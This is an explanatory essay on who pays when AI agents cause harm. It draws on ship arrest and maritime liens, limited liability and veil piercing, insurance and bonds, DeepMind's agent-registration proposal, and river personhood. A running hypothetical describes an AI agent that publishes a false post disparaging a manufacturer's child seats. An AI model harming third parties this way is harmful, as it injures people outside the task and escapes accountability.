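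When nobody provides security, the court can order a sale. In the United States the mortgage bank or the largest creditor usually asks for one, as Chambers notes. The buyer takes the ship free of earlier debts, and the creditors' claims move from the ship to the sale money, under the statute in OpenJurist's *46 USC 31326*. This clean title does little to protect the buyer if a court in another country lets an old creditor arrest the ship again, so a UN treaty now requires its members to recognise one another's court sales. The treaty took effect on 17 February for Barbados, El Salvador and Spain, according to UNCITRAL's *The Beijing Convention on the Judicial Sale of Ships Enters into Force* (2026), and takes effect for the European Union on 15 December, according to UNIS Vienna (2026), a UN press office.

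The usual order of payment, which a Canadian court confirmed in *Brotchie v. The Karie T* (1994), is the marshal's costs, then maritime liens, then registered mortgages. A maritime lien is a claim that attaches to the ship when an event such as a collision occurs, and it stays attached when the ship changes hands. Suppose a ship does $300,000 of damage to a pier, and its owner also owes a bank $2 million on a registered mortgage. If the ship sells for $1 million and the marshal has spent $100,000, the pier's operator gets its full $300,000 and the bank gets the remaining $600,000. Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, thinks company law could usefully draw on this order. The order favours injured outsiders and crew, who did not choose to become creditors in the way a lender does.

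Arresting and selling a ship can be expensive. When the Federal Court of Australia ordered the sale of the *Yangtze Fortune* in 2023, the highest bidder failed to complete the purchase and the ship went to the second highest. After the costs of arrest and sale and the crew's claims, about US$4.7 million and A$40,000 remained for the other claimants. Canadian Lawyer describes a smaller vessel that a surveyor valued in 2025 at US$699,000, less than its debts. One claimant reported having already spent more than $150,000 on storing and preserving it.

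### Whether the ship is really the defendant

In his 1881 lecture *Early Forms of Liability*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the practical reason for suing ships. The ship is the only security available against a foreign owner, and seizing it is easier than sending one's own citizens to seek a remedy in foreign courts.

Holmes doubted that the rule came from this. In medieval England the Crown could take an object that had caused a death, such as a sword, a horse or a tree, even if its owner had done nothing wrong. If a man fell from a ship in fresh water and drowned, the Crown took the ship. Holmes thought the habit of blaming the object had survived in admiralty law and later acquired a sensible justification. Corcione reports a different history from the maritime scholar William Tetley, in which courts began seizing property to force stubborn defendants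 to appear, so the target was always the owner.

American courts took the idea of a guilty ship furthest. In 1818 Chief Justice John Marshall described a case as a proceeding against a vessel "for an offence committed by the vessel", even though the owner had not authorised it. In 1901 the Supreme Court held that a ship is liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of it, including someone leasing it. Holmes had already pointed out that this is odd, since no one would think of seizing a stable's horse and wagon because a customer who hired them ran somebody down. He wrote that saying the ship must pay was "simply a dramatic way of saying" that a court will sell one person's property to pay for another person's wrong.

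Anderson takes the American cases more seriously and argues that the ship worked as an early kind of company. It had its own debts and could even hold a fishing permit, and its captain could bind it in ways that its owners could not. But an American ship has almost no rights to go with its liabilities. In 1869 the Supreme Court refused to let a steamboat bring an appeal in its own name, so a ship's owners must sue for it.

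Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that a ship has even that much legal personality. American courts have also heard lawsuits against 422 casks of wine and packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, which nobody considers legal persons. Such lawsuits let a court decide who gets the property when the people with an interest in it are absent or unknown, and the decision binds all of them.

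The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar view in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* in 1997. Ten years earlier, a fire broke out on the *Indian Grace* while it was carrying munitions from Sweden to India. The Indian government sued the shipowner in India over the small part of the cargo that the crew had thrown overboard, and won about £7,200, according to Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*. It also brought an action in rem in England for about £2.6 million, covering the whole cargo in that hold. A British statute bars a second lawsuit over the same matter between the same parties once a foreign court has given judgment. The government argued that the parties were different, because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England.

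Johan Steyn, one of the judges, compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which builders remove once the building can stand without it. He said the idea that a ship could be a defendant "was always a fiction" and had served its purpose of protecting the Admiralty Court's powers. The owner had been the defendant from the moment the Indian government served the English claim, so the government lost.

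Corcione thinks the judges went too far. If the action is against the owner, it is hard to explain why a maritime lien binds an innocent buyer who did not own the ship at the time of the collision. Steyn knew about this difficulty but put it aside because the case did not involve a lien. The objection is a good one, but it does not show that the ship must be a legal person, since a lien can follow a ship through a sale much as a mortgage follows a house. French law does not treat the ship as a person at all. French courts arrest it as the owner's property, even for debts unrelated to shipping.

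The claimant usually gets the same money under either theory. The difference matters when the person at fault is not the owner, as with a leased ship, or when the owner has sold the ship since the accident. Both situations are likely with AI agents, because one company may supply an agent that another operates, and an operator can transfer an account to someone else in minutes.

### How owners leave less to seize

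In 1851 Congress allowed shipowners to cap their liability, which limits what a claimant can recover by seizing a ship. As Holmes recounts, an owner could in most cases meet this liability by surrendering the ship and the money due for its voyage, because legislators thought a merchant should lose only what he had put at risk. The cap applies even if the accident destroyed the ship. It does not protect owners who knew about the fault, and courts have sometimes raised it by adding together the values of several vessels that were working jointly, under what Anderson calls the "flotilla doctrine".

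Limiting an owner's liability to what is left of the ship can produce absurd results. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, its owner asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of a salvaged lifeboat. (Britain now calculates its caps from a ship's tonnage, which avoids this particular outcome.) The British government waited for the *Lake Palourde*, another tanker with the same owner, to call at Singapore and had it arrested there. Britain and France eventually settled for £3 million.

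Lawyers call this a sister-ship arrest. English law allows it for many claims if the person liable also owns the other ship. The Indian government also used it. According to vLex's *The Indian Endurance*, the government served its claim over the *Indian Grace* on the *Indian Endurance*. The court released the *Indian Endurance* once the owner's insurer had provided security.

Shipowners responded by putting each ship into a company of its own. A group with twenty tankers may have twenty companies, so a creditor of one company has no second ship to arrest. English courts generally respect this arrangement, but South African courts can arrest an "associated ship" that belongs to a different company under the same control. The claimant still has to prove who controls both companies, and often lacks that information.

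Flags of convenience make that proof harder. An owner can register a ship in a country with which it has no other connection, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers. The country of registration is supposed to inspect the ship, but it also earns fees from owners, who could register their ships elsewhere. A large ship does, however, carry an identification number that stays the same when its name, flag or owner changes, so people can identify the ship without knowing who controls it.

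When the debts exceed the ship's value, the owner may abandon it, often leaving a crew on board without wages or supplies. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, counted 312 abandoned ships with 3,133 seafarers in 2024, up from 132 ships the year before. Crew members are among the first to be paid from the sale of a ship, but a sale can take months and they need food in the meantime. Since 2017 an international labour convention has therefore required shipowners to carry insurance that pays for an abandoned crew's essentials and journey home, and for up to four months of unpaid wages. The crew can claim directly from the insurer.

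Oil pollution law had taken the same step earlier, largely because of the *Torrey Canyon* spill. Under the international convention on oil spills, the registered owner of a tanker is liable for pollution without proof of fault, up to a cap. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and ports check the certificate. Victims can sue the insurer directly, so they do not need to find the owner or catch the ship. The insurer can avoid liability only in narrow circumstances, such as deliberate misconduct by the owner.

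These checks fail against ships that avoid strict ports. The "shadow fleet" consists mostly of old tankers that carry sanctioned oil from countries such as Russia and Iran, with hidden owners, doubtful insurance and sometimes a false flag. Estimates of its size range from several hundred tankers to well over a thousand, depending on the definition. If one breaks up, a coastal state may find that the wreck is worthless, the company that owned it has no assets and the insurer does not respond.

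### The hull, the port and the sale

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the ship as a model for AI agents that nobody can trace to an owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They would make such an agent "addressable" by listing it in an official register or giving it a cryptographic identity. A court could then seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

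The DeepMind proposal rejects the simpler rule that every agent must have a responsible human or company as insufficient, because owners die, disappear or hide. The example of a dead owner is weaker than it seems, because the owner's property passes to an estate, and an executor who knows about the agent can shut it down. Hidden owners are a bigger problem, but they are also a problem for the DeepMind proposal. Someone has to register the agent and give it funds before it does any harm, and a person who is hiding won't want to do either. The proposal needs a way to make unregistered agents useless.

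A ship is worth seizing because there is only one of it and it is expensive. The agent in the child-seat case consists of instructions, a memory of past work and a few access keys, and it runs on another company's model. If a court seizes it, the shop owner can restore a copy from a backup. Leibo and colleagues compare a cloned agent to a "phoenix company", a new company that takes over a failed one's business and leaves the debts behind. Their solution is to create something scarce that a court could seize, a registered title that an agent would need in order to trade. The title might require a deposit, which the agent would forfeit for violations. Registers would record which agent had created which, and new agents from a sanctioned operator might start on probation.

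The law could also decide what counts as the same agent. Anderson notes that a ship remains the same ship even if its owners have replaced every plank, because courts look at its continuous identity, not its materials. If an agent's identity depended on a registration, like a ship's permanent number, the agent would stay linked to an earlier harm even if its operator edited its memory or switched models, as the operator in Shambaugh's case did.

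A ship must also come into port sooner or later. An agent has to use a model, a server and usually a payment service and some platforms, and the companies that provide these could act as its ports. Leibo and colleagues rely most on model suppliers, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. These companies could check an agent's registration and refuse service to one under sanction. Other agents that dealt with it would risk sanctions themselves, which the paper compares to medieval outlawry. An operator who runs an open model on a home computer does not need these suppliers, but the agent still needs a platform to reach an audience.

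In some ways software is easier to arrest than a ship. A hosting company can freeze an agent and keep a copy of it cheaply, without paying for a crew or a berth, and can preserve its logs as evidence. If the agent pays for its own servers, seizing its funds would also soon stop it. A court can seize money in a bank account, but a blockchain wallet is harder to seize because nobody can spend from it without its secret key. The issuer of a digital currency can sometimes freeze the balance, however.

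Arrest would be easy to abuse for the same reason. A competitor with a weak claim could shut down a shop's agent during the shop's busiest week. Shipping rules let an owner get the ship back by providing security, and courts would need to offer agents' operators the same option.

The comparison between ships and AI agents is weakest when a court sells what it has seized. Bidders pay for a ship because the winner alone will own it, with a title that courts elsewhere should respect. The buyer of an agent gets a copy and cannot know how many others exist. The agent's memory may also hold customers' private information, which the court could not properly sell. In most cases there would be nothing to auction, and the claimant could collect only from money set aside beforehand.

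The DeepMind paper offers a Roman precedent for such a fund. A slaveholder could give an enslaved person a separate sum, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to that sum. The paper suggests a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance to cover damage an agent causes. This is the most useful part of the proposal, and it does not depend on legal personhood. English courts still arrest ships although the House of Lords has dismissed the idea of a ship as defendant as a fiction, and a court could likewise order payment from an agent's fund without treating the agent as a person.

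### The child-seat claim with and without a bond

Suppose the platform requires a $50,000 bond before an agent may post. The shop owner has only $15,000, so an insurer provides the bond for a yearly premium and agrees not to seek reimbursement from the owner for anything it pays out. The agent owns nothing. The table shows what the manufacturer collects on its $100,000 claim, before legal costs.

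| | No bond | $50,000 bond | $50,000 bond that also caps liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has $15,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 | $50,000 |
| Nobody can find the owner | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The owner is a rich company | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The right to sue the agent lets the manufacturer collect more only if there is a bond. The manufacturer can then claim from the insurer, as the victims of an oil spill can, and if the owner disappears it loses $15,000 instead of everything it is owed.

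The third column shows why copying the whole shipping model is risky. Shipowners accepted liability for oil spills without proof of fault, but with a cap, and operators of AI agents would probably ask for the same bargain. A cap makes no difference to the manufacturer when the owner has vanished. It costs the manufacturer $15,000 when the owner is the small shop and $50,000 when the owner is a rich company, the only defendant that could have paid in full without a bond.

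Operators could also copy the one-ship company by giving the riskiest work to an agent with the smallest bond. Under a rule like the flotilla doctrine, a court could combine the bonds of agents that worked together. If three agents, each with a $50,000 bond, had run the campaign against the child seats, the combined $150,000 would pay the manufacturer in full. The DeepMind paper likewise considers spreading sanctions to an agent's supervisors and organisation. If several victims shared one bond, the order of payment would also matter, and a rule like the one for ships would put the manufacturer ahead of any lender.

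A bond gives the insurer a reason to prevent the harm, because it now stands to lose $50,000, while the shop owner has little more to lose than before. The insurer can ask whether anyone reads the posts before they appear, charge more if nobody does, and refuse cover after an incident. That makes it a better supervisor than a platform whose terms put all responsibility on the user, as long as it can see the agent's records. The platform must also check that the bond is real, as ports check tankers' certificates. Operators who object to the premium can move to a platform that does not require a bond. A false post there would do the manufacturer just as much harm if the retailer read it.

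## Companies and limited liability

A shipping group can protect itself by putting each tanker in its own company, because limited liability means owners lose only what they put in. Any business can use this rule, including one that runs AI agents. People who want AI agents to be legal persons often cite companies as the precedent, so it matters how people harmed by companies have fared.

### What a company adds

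A company is a legal person separate from the people who own and run it. It can own property, make contracts and file lawsuits in its own name, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explains.

A company's separate legal identity helps outsiders. Someone injured by a delivery firm's van can sue the firm under one name, at its registered address, without tracking down forty shareholders. The firm's property is also separate from its shareholders'. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, that person's creditors can take the shares but ordinarily not the vans, so the vans can still be sold to pay the injured person.

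Arbel (2026) would apply this to AI agents through an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own, so that the agents' actions can be traced to a human owner. That owner may still not have to pay, even when their identity is known.

Limited liability for owners is a separate rule, and lawmakers can create companies without it. California did so until 1931. A shareholder there who held 2% of a company owed 2% of each of its debts, although this liability expired three years after the company took on the debt. Thompson (1991) recounts this history in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* and notes that it is uncertain how often creditors used the rule.

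Suppose the shop owner, who has $15,000, forms a company, puts $5,000 into it and has it open the agent's account. The manufacturer sues the company over the child-seat post, wins $100,000 and collects $5,000. The manufacturer can still sue the owner for anything the owner did personally, because limited liability protects the owner from the company's debts but not from claims over the owner's own wrongs. An owner who told the agent to post for the shop may well have authorised the publication. A friend who had bought shares in the company and never touched the agent would not be liable. A parent company that left the agent to a subsidiary would usually not be liable either.

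### The argument over who should pay

The classic defence of limited liability concerns investors who take no part in running the company. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, build on the law professor Henry Manne's work to argue that without limited liability, owning even one share would put all of an investor's property at risk. Wealthy people would therefore avoid small investments, invest in fewer companies and watch each one more closely. Thompson adds that the risk of owning a share would depend partly on how rich the other shareholders were, since creditors would pursue whoever could pay.

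Lenders can protect themselves against a thinly funded company by charging more interest, demanding security or refusing the loan. The manufacturer could do none of this, because it had no dealings with the shop.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the usual defence of limited liability fails for torts such as defamation. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. A dangerous business can make money for its owner even if the harm it does exceeds the value it produces, so too many people start one.

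Owners also have reasons to keep few assets in the company. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a small taxi firm. If it buys another cab, people injured by its existing cabs can seize that one too. Borrowing makes things worse for victims, because secured lenders get paid before them. An owner can also close the company and take out the money before anyone discovers the harm. State law commonly makes shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for three to five years, but some hazards take longer to appear.

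Hansmann and Kraakman's remedy is much like California's old rule, but limited to torts. If a company with $5 million owes victims $10 million, a shareholder with 2% of the shares would pay 2% of the missing $5 million, or $100,000. That shareholder would owe no more even if the others had no money, so buyers of shares would not need to investigate one another. Contract creditors could still collect only from the company. Hansmann and Kraakman do not claim to have settled the matter, which they think depends on facts that are hard to establish, but they think defenders of limited liability now have the burden of producing those facts.

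If shareholders were liable for a company's debts, collecting from them would be difficult. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, points out that a claim against a large company could require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and that shares in the riskiest American companies might end up with foreign entities whose owners have limited liability under foreign law. LoPucki would instead make only a company's controllers liable without limit, as Nina Mendelson proposed in 2002, and would require them to accept the authority of American courts before doing business in the country. This approach fits a business that runs AI agents through small companies, since it often has one controller and no scattered shareholders to protect.

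Neither reform can make an owner pay more than they have. Even with unlimited liability, the manufacturer would collect no more than the shop owner's $15,000. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that personal bankruptcy also limits liability.

Defenders also doubt that many victims go unpaid. Schley calls the whole thing a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated people are.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

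In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold the firm its raw materials and bought the finished product. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined the firm $3.8 million. By then, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 1999), the firm was worth $32, and it never paid the fine.

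Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether large companies commonly moved dangerous work elsewhere to escape liability. They studied diseases that workers develop long after exposure to a dangerous substance, for which American employers faced much greater liability from the early 1970s. If large companies were doing this, more small firms should have appeared in the more dangerous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins measured danger by how often workers came into contact with known or suspected carcinogens. Their regression on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 showed a strong link between danger and entry after liability rose.

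The reason the firms appeared is less clear. Hansmann and Kraakman describe the study as showing that a very large proportion of the new firms mainly wanted to avoid liability, but acknowledge in a footnote that it does not report how many were subsidiaries of larger companies. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) argue instead that higher liability can attract small firms even if no large company moves any of its operations out, because a small firm that would go bankrupt after an accident has lower costs than a rich competitor that would have to pay. They cite a later analysis of the same data that found more direct evidence of large companies giving up stages of production, and suggest that this happened alongside the entry of small firms.

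In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills. The number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up smaller waste sites rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt the rule. After allowing for that, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. A later version of the paper adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier work, though there were not necessarily more of them. Liability therefore seems to make companies more careful, but also to shift some of the danger to companies that cannot pay.

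The best evidence comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), which studies a change in the law that affected only some of the country. When a subsidiary cannot pay to clean up its pollution, the EPA may try to collect from the parent. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was liable. Some held it liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Others required grounds that would defeat limited liability under ordinary company law. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now has to pay only on those ordinary grounds or if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget do not count as running the facility.

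The ruling gave parents more protection in the regions with the broader tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel used EPA data for 1994 to 2003 on the plants of 6,953 parent companies to compare the two sets of regions before and after the ruling, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. In the regions where parents gained protection, plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not noticeably change, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, as the theory predicts.

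The companies reported their own emissions, although the EPA audits the figures. The 5% to 9% increase is also fairly modest, perhaps because other environmental rules still applied to working plants. Businesses that run AI agents often have no comparable regulator, so the effect could be larger for them.

The study is relevant to a proposal by Brensing (2026) to place AI-run operating companies inside holding companies that humans control. Brensing is developing a pilot with EU limited companies. This structure keeps humans in charge, but the holding company would have the kind of protection that *Bestfoods* strengthened. If it supervised the AI only from a distance, an outsider could probably collect only from the operating company.

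Akey and Appel also partly answer Schley's question about the missing victims. The EPA brought pollution claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims. When a polluter cannot pay, a public fund can cover the cleanup, so many of the uncompensated victims are taxpayers.

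### When courts look behind the company

A court can sometimes ignore a company's separate legal personality and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Thompson studied the American veil-piercing decisions in a legal database up to 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 636 of 1,583 cases, or 40%. The rate varied with the type of claim and the type of owner.

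| Kind of case | Cases | Veil pierced |
|---|---|---|
| Claim based on a contract | 779 | 42% |
| Claim based on a tort | 226 | 31% |
| Company with one individual shareholder | 276 | 50% |
| Private company with more than three individual shareholders | 263 | 35% |
| Subsidiary, to reach its parent company | 386 | 37% |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 9 | 0% |

Thompson found that courts pierced the veil less often for tort victims than for people with contracts. Many scholars had expected the opposite, because tort victims never chose to deal with the company. Part of the reason for the gap is that courts nearly always pierce the veil when an owner has misled someone about the company, which happens mostly in contract cases. But contract claims succeeded more often even without those cases.

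The 40% is not the manufacturer's chance of winning, because most disputes settle, many decisions go unreported, and people with hopeless claims may never sue. In *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen found lower rates in the years after Thompson's study but no significant downward trend once they combined the later studies.

In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions in which the owners lost. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken money out of the company. Honest owners of a company with little money are much safer. According to LoPucki, setting up a company with too little money is not enough by itself for a court to pierce the veil.

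The shop owner who put $5,000 into a company and left it there would therefore probably keep the protection, but an owner who emptied the company's account after learning about the child-seat post would probably lose it.

Courts also consider whether the owners mixed the company's money and records with their own. People who run several small companies are often careless about this, which has helped victims win claims against them. Software could keep separate accounts and minutes for a hundred companies without a mistake, so a well-organised operator of AI agents may be harder to hold personally liable than the owners of a disorganised family business.

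### Rules that partly make up for the shield

Courts seldom make the owners of an honestly run company personally liable, so lawmakers and judges have added other ways to hold someone accountable. Most of these lead to punishment or better supervision rather than compensation for victims.

Directors must act carefully and loyally, and in Delaware they must also make a good-faith effort to learn about serious dangers. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the shareholders had alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. But directors owe these duties to the company, so any damages go to the company and not to the victims' families.

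Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, considers how to impose duties on an AI that manages a company. The owners would write the duties into its contract, approve certain decisions, monitor it and keep the power to remove it. Rhee expects the owners to monitor it partly because they might be liable to outsiders. That incentive is weak if they invested only a few thousand dollars and can lose no more than that.

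Some laws punish executives personally. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors only had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. A similar rule for AI agents would give a named person a strong reason to read what the agents post. However, Park's fine was $250, and even a larger fine would not have compensated anyone.

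Punishing or suing the right person requires knowing who controls the company. Since 2016, Britain has published the names of people with significant control over companies. A 2021 American law required many small companies to report their true owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the general public. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, has responded to such setbacks by calling for an end to limited liability.

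A company that has broken the law may also have to accept an independent monitor. The bank HSBC accepted one for five years in 2012, when it settled American charges over money laundering. A monitor can see internal records that a victim cannot, and an outsider would want the same access to an operator's logs. But in 2017 an appeals court refused to make public a report by HSBC's monitor.

Rules on capital and insurance do the most for victims, because they provide money. LoPucki notes that no general law makes American companies hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, but some industries have such rules. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that operators of oil facilities and hazardous-waste landfills must show they have enough assets or insurance.

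In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, the economist Judson Boomhower used this law to compare small drillers with large ones. He found that small drillers polluted less and produced less once they had to insure, and that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Bankruptcy had apparently been protecting some small drillers from the cost of their accidents. Orts (2026), in *People and Persons*, suggests high standards of tort liability for AI, and perhaps compulsory insurance.

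### One company or a hundred

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines what would happen if AI systems became legal persons whose owners had limited liability (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). His first concern is that these entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide one business among many of them.

Suppose a business runs AI agents that together have a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm. If one company with $5 million runs all of them, it pays $5 million when the harm occurs, or $50,000 a year on average. If the owner instead divides the same agents and money among 100 companies with $50,000 each, only the company whose agent caused the harm has to pay, so the companies together pay an average of $500 a year. The expected harm is $100,000 a year either way, but the part that victims bear rises from $50,000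 to $99,500.

This assumes that the overall chance of harm stays at 1%, that one company's agent causes all of it, that this company pays out everything it has, and that courts treat all 100 companies as legally separate. It also leaves out legal costs and the cost of running the companies.

That last assumption matters because splitting saves the owner $49,500 a year on average, so it is not worthwhile if each of the 99 extra companies costs more than $500 a year in fees, accounts and tax returns. These costs have probably discouraged much splitting, but they would no longer do so if software could create and run a company for a few dollars. A government could restore the cost with a charge. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Michael Simkovic, 2018) proposes charging companies for limited liability, with higher prices in riskier industries.

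A minimum capital requirement for each company does much less. If the law required $250,000, the owner could run 20 companies with five times as many agents in each. The average cost would be $2,500 a year, still only 2.5% of the expected harm. Zucca likewise finds that entities combining a few units of activity keep most of the protection.

The table compares these arrangements with three remedies. The insurance premiums cover only expected claims, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit.

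| Arrangement | Victims receive if the harm occurs | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $5 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| 100 companies with $50,000 each | $50,000 | $500 |
| 20 companies with $250,000 each | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| 100 companies, each liable for the others' harm | $5 million | $50,000 |
| 100 companies, each insured for $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 in premiums |
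| 100 companies, with the AI model's developer paying what they cannot | $10 million | $500 for the companies and $99,500 for the developer |

The average cost affects how careful people are. Suppose a yearly safety test costs $20,000 and would halve the chance of harm to 0.5%, preventing $50,000 of expected harm. One company with $5 million would save $25,000 in expected liability, so it should buy the test. The 100 companies would save $250 between them, so they would not. With full insurance, the test would lower premiums by $50,000 and be worth buying, provided the insurer could check that someone had done it. A developer who had to pay what the companies could not would save $49,750 and would also buy it.

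### One defect in every agent

Zucca's second concern is that insurance is harder to provide when the same model runs all the agents. Suppose each of the 100 companies has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss like the manufacturer's. If these risks are independent, an insurer expects about one claim a year and can cover it by charging each company $1,000. The chance of more than five claims in a year is about one in 2,000.

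If the whole risk comes from a defect in the shared model, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 100 claims at once. The average number of claims is the same, but an insurer that has collected $100,000 in premiums would owe $10 million if those claims came. It would have to hold much larger reserves, raise its prices or refuse to cover defects in the model. Without insurance, each of the 100 companies would pay its $50,000, and victims would recover half of their losses.

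The model's developer can repair it and the 100 companies cannot, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their models. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. The lender may then stop caring whether borrowers can repay, so regulators generally make it keep at least 5% of the risk. Investors can refuse to buy the loans or demand a lower price, but the manufacturer had no such choice.

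Zucca concludes that a developer should bear nearly all of the loss that operators cannot pay. A developer who bore only 5% of the unpaid loss would save about $2,500 a year from the $20,000 safety test and would skip it. If the test cost $45,000, it would still prevent more harm than it cost, but only a developer who bore more than 90% of the unpaid loss would buy it. When nobody can observe a developer's safety work, Zucca would make the developer bear the full harm that its defects cause.

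Ordinary capital rules could miss this danger. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. Under such a rule, a company would not have to hold any capital against a shared failure with a 0.4% yearly chance, however many people it would harm, so the company would have almost no reward for preventing it. Splitting a business can have the same effect. Each of the 100 companies in the earlier example has a 0.01% chance of causing the $10 million harm, so a rule applied to each company separately would not require any of them to hold capital against it.

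Zucca would combine the liability of all entities under common control, much as courts have combined the values of ships that worked together. LoPucki's proposal would reach the controlling owner directly. Both proposals require finding out who is in control, which is difficult where ownership registers are closed or unreliable.

Zucca would also make developers hold capital against defects in their models. Otherwise a developer could put a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets and itself rely on *Bestfoods*-style protection. This rule would be harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer may be abroad or have little money, and may not know who is using the model.

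Developer liability could also make operators less careful. A shop that can lose at most $5,000 has little reason to write cautious instructions, and even less if it expects the developer to settle with anyone who complains. The manufacturer would also have to prove that a defect in the model caused the post. If the agent lied about the child seats because the owner had told it to win customers at any cost, a court might find no defect in the model. The manufacturer could then collect only the $5,000 held by the shop's company, unless it could show that the owner was personally at fault.

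## Rivers with legal personhood

Legislatures gave companies legal personality largely so that people could trade with them and sue them. Since 2016, courts and lawmakers in several countries have given rivers a similar status, but so that somebody could go to court on their behalf. A river cannot instruct a lawyer, so someone had to decide who would act as its guardian, who would pay and who would check the guardian's work. An AI agent with rights of its own would raise the same problems.

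### Stone's guardians

*Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972), by an American law professor, makes the best-known argument for such rights. It considers a factory that pollutes a stream. A landowner downstream could sue for their own losses, but nobody could sue for the harm to the stream. If the landowner didn't care, or accepted a payment to drop the case, the pollution continued.

Stone proposed treating the stream as the law treats an adult who can no longer manage their own affairs. An environmental group could ask a court to make it the stream's guardian. It could then inspect the stream, sue in the stream's name and put any damages into a trust fund for repairs. To anyone who found this absurd, Stone pointed out that the law had once treated children as less than persons and already gave rights to trusts and corporations.

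The objection that no guardian can know what a stream needs is harder to answer. Stone replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water more easily than the Attorney General could tell when the United States wanted to appeal against a judgment. His reply is less convincing for a river whose dam supplies clean electricity, or where anglers want trout that eat the native fish, because the guardian then has to choose between different ideas of a healthy river.

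Stone also saw that a river with rights might have liabilities. Rivers drown people and flood crops, and he suggested the river's trust fund could pay the victims. But he found it hard to say whether the Nile was responsible for its own floods, or whether the mountains or the snow were. Lawmakers who took up his idea have mostly avoided this question.

Stone rushed to publish the article so that Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court would see it. In 1972 the court ruled 4–3 that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had no standing to sue the Walt Disney Company, and Douglas cited Stone's research in his dissent, according to USC Gould School of Law. Douglas noted that ships and corporations already appeared in court as parties.

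### The Whanganui settlement

New Zealand's Whanganui River owes its legal personhood to a long dispute over who controlled it. The Māori tribes, or iwi, who live along the river first petitioned Parliament in the 1870s. The Crown (the New Zealand state) later worked on the river to run steamers and extract minerals, which destroyed fisheries, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. The iwi also objected to the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power, according to New Zealand Parliament's account of the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*.

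Legal personhood let the Crown and Māori settle the Whanganui River claims without either side owning the river. Reynecke, in *The Braided River of Legal Personality*, calls it a compromise and blames the Crown's unwillingness to give up power and property to Māori. The two sides set out their agreement in a 2014 deed of settlement, *Ruruku Whakatupua*, and New Zealand's Parliament put it into law through the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Act makes the whole river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

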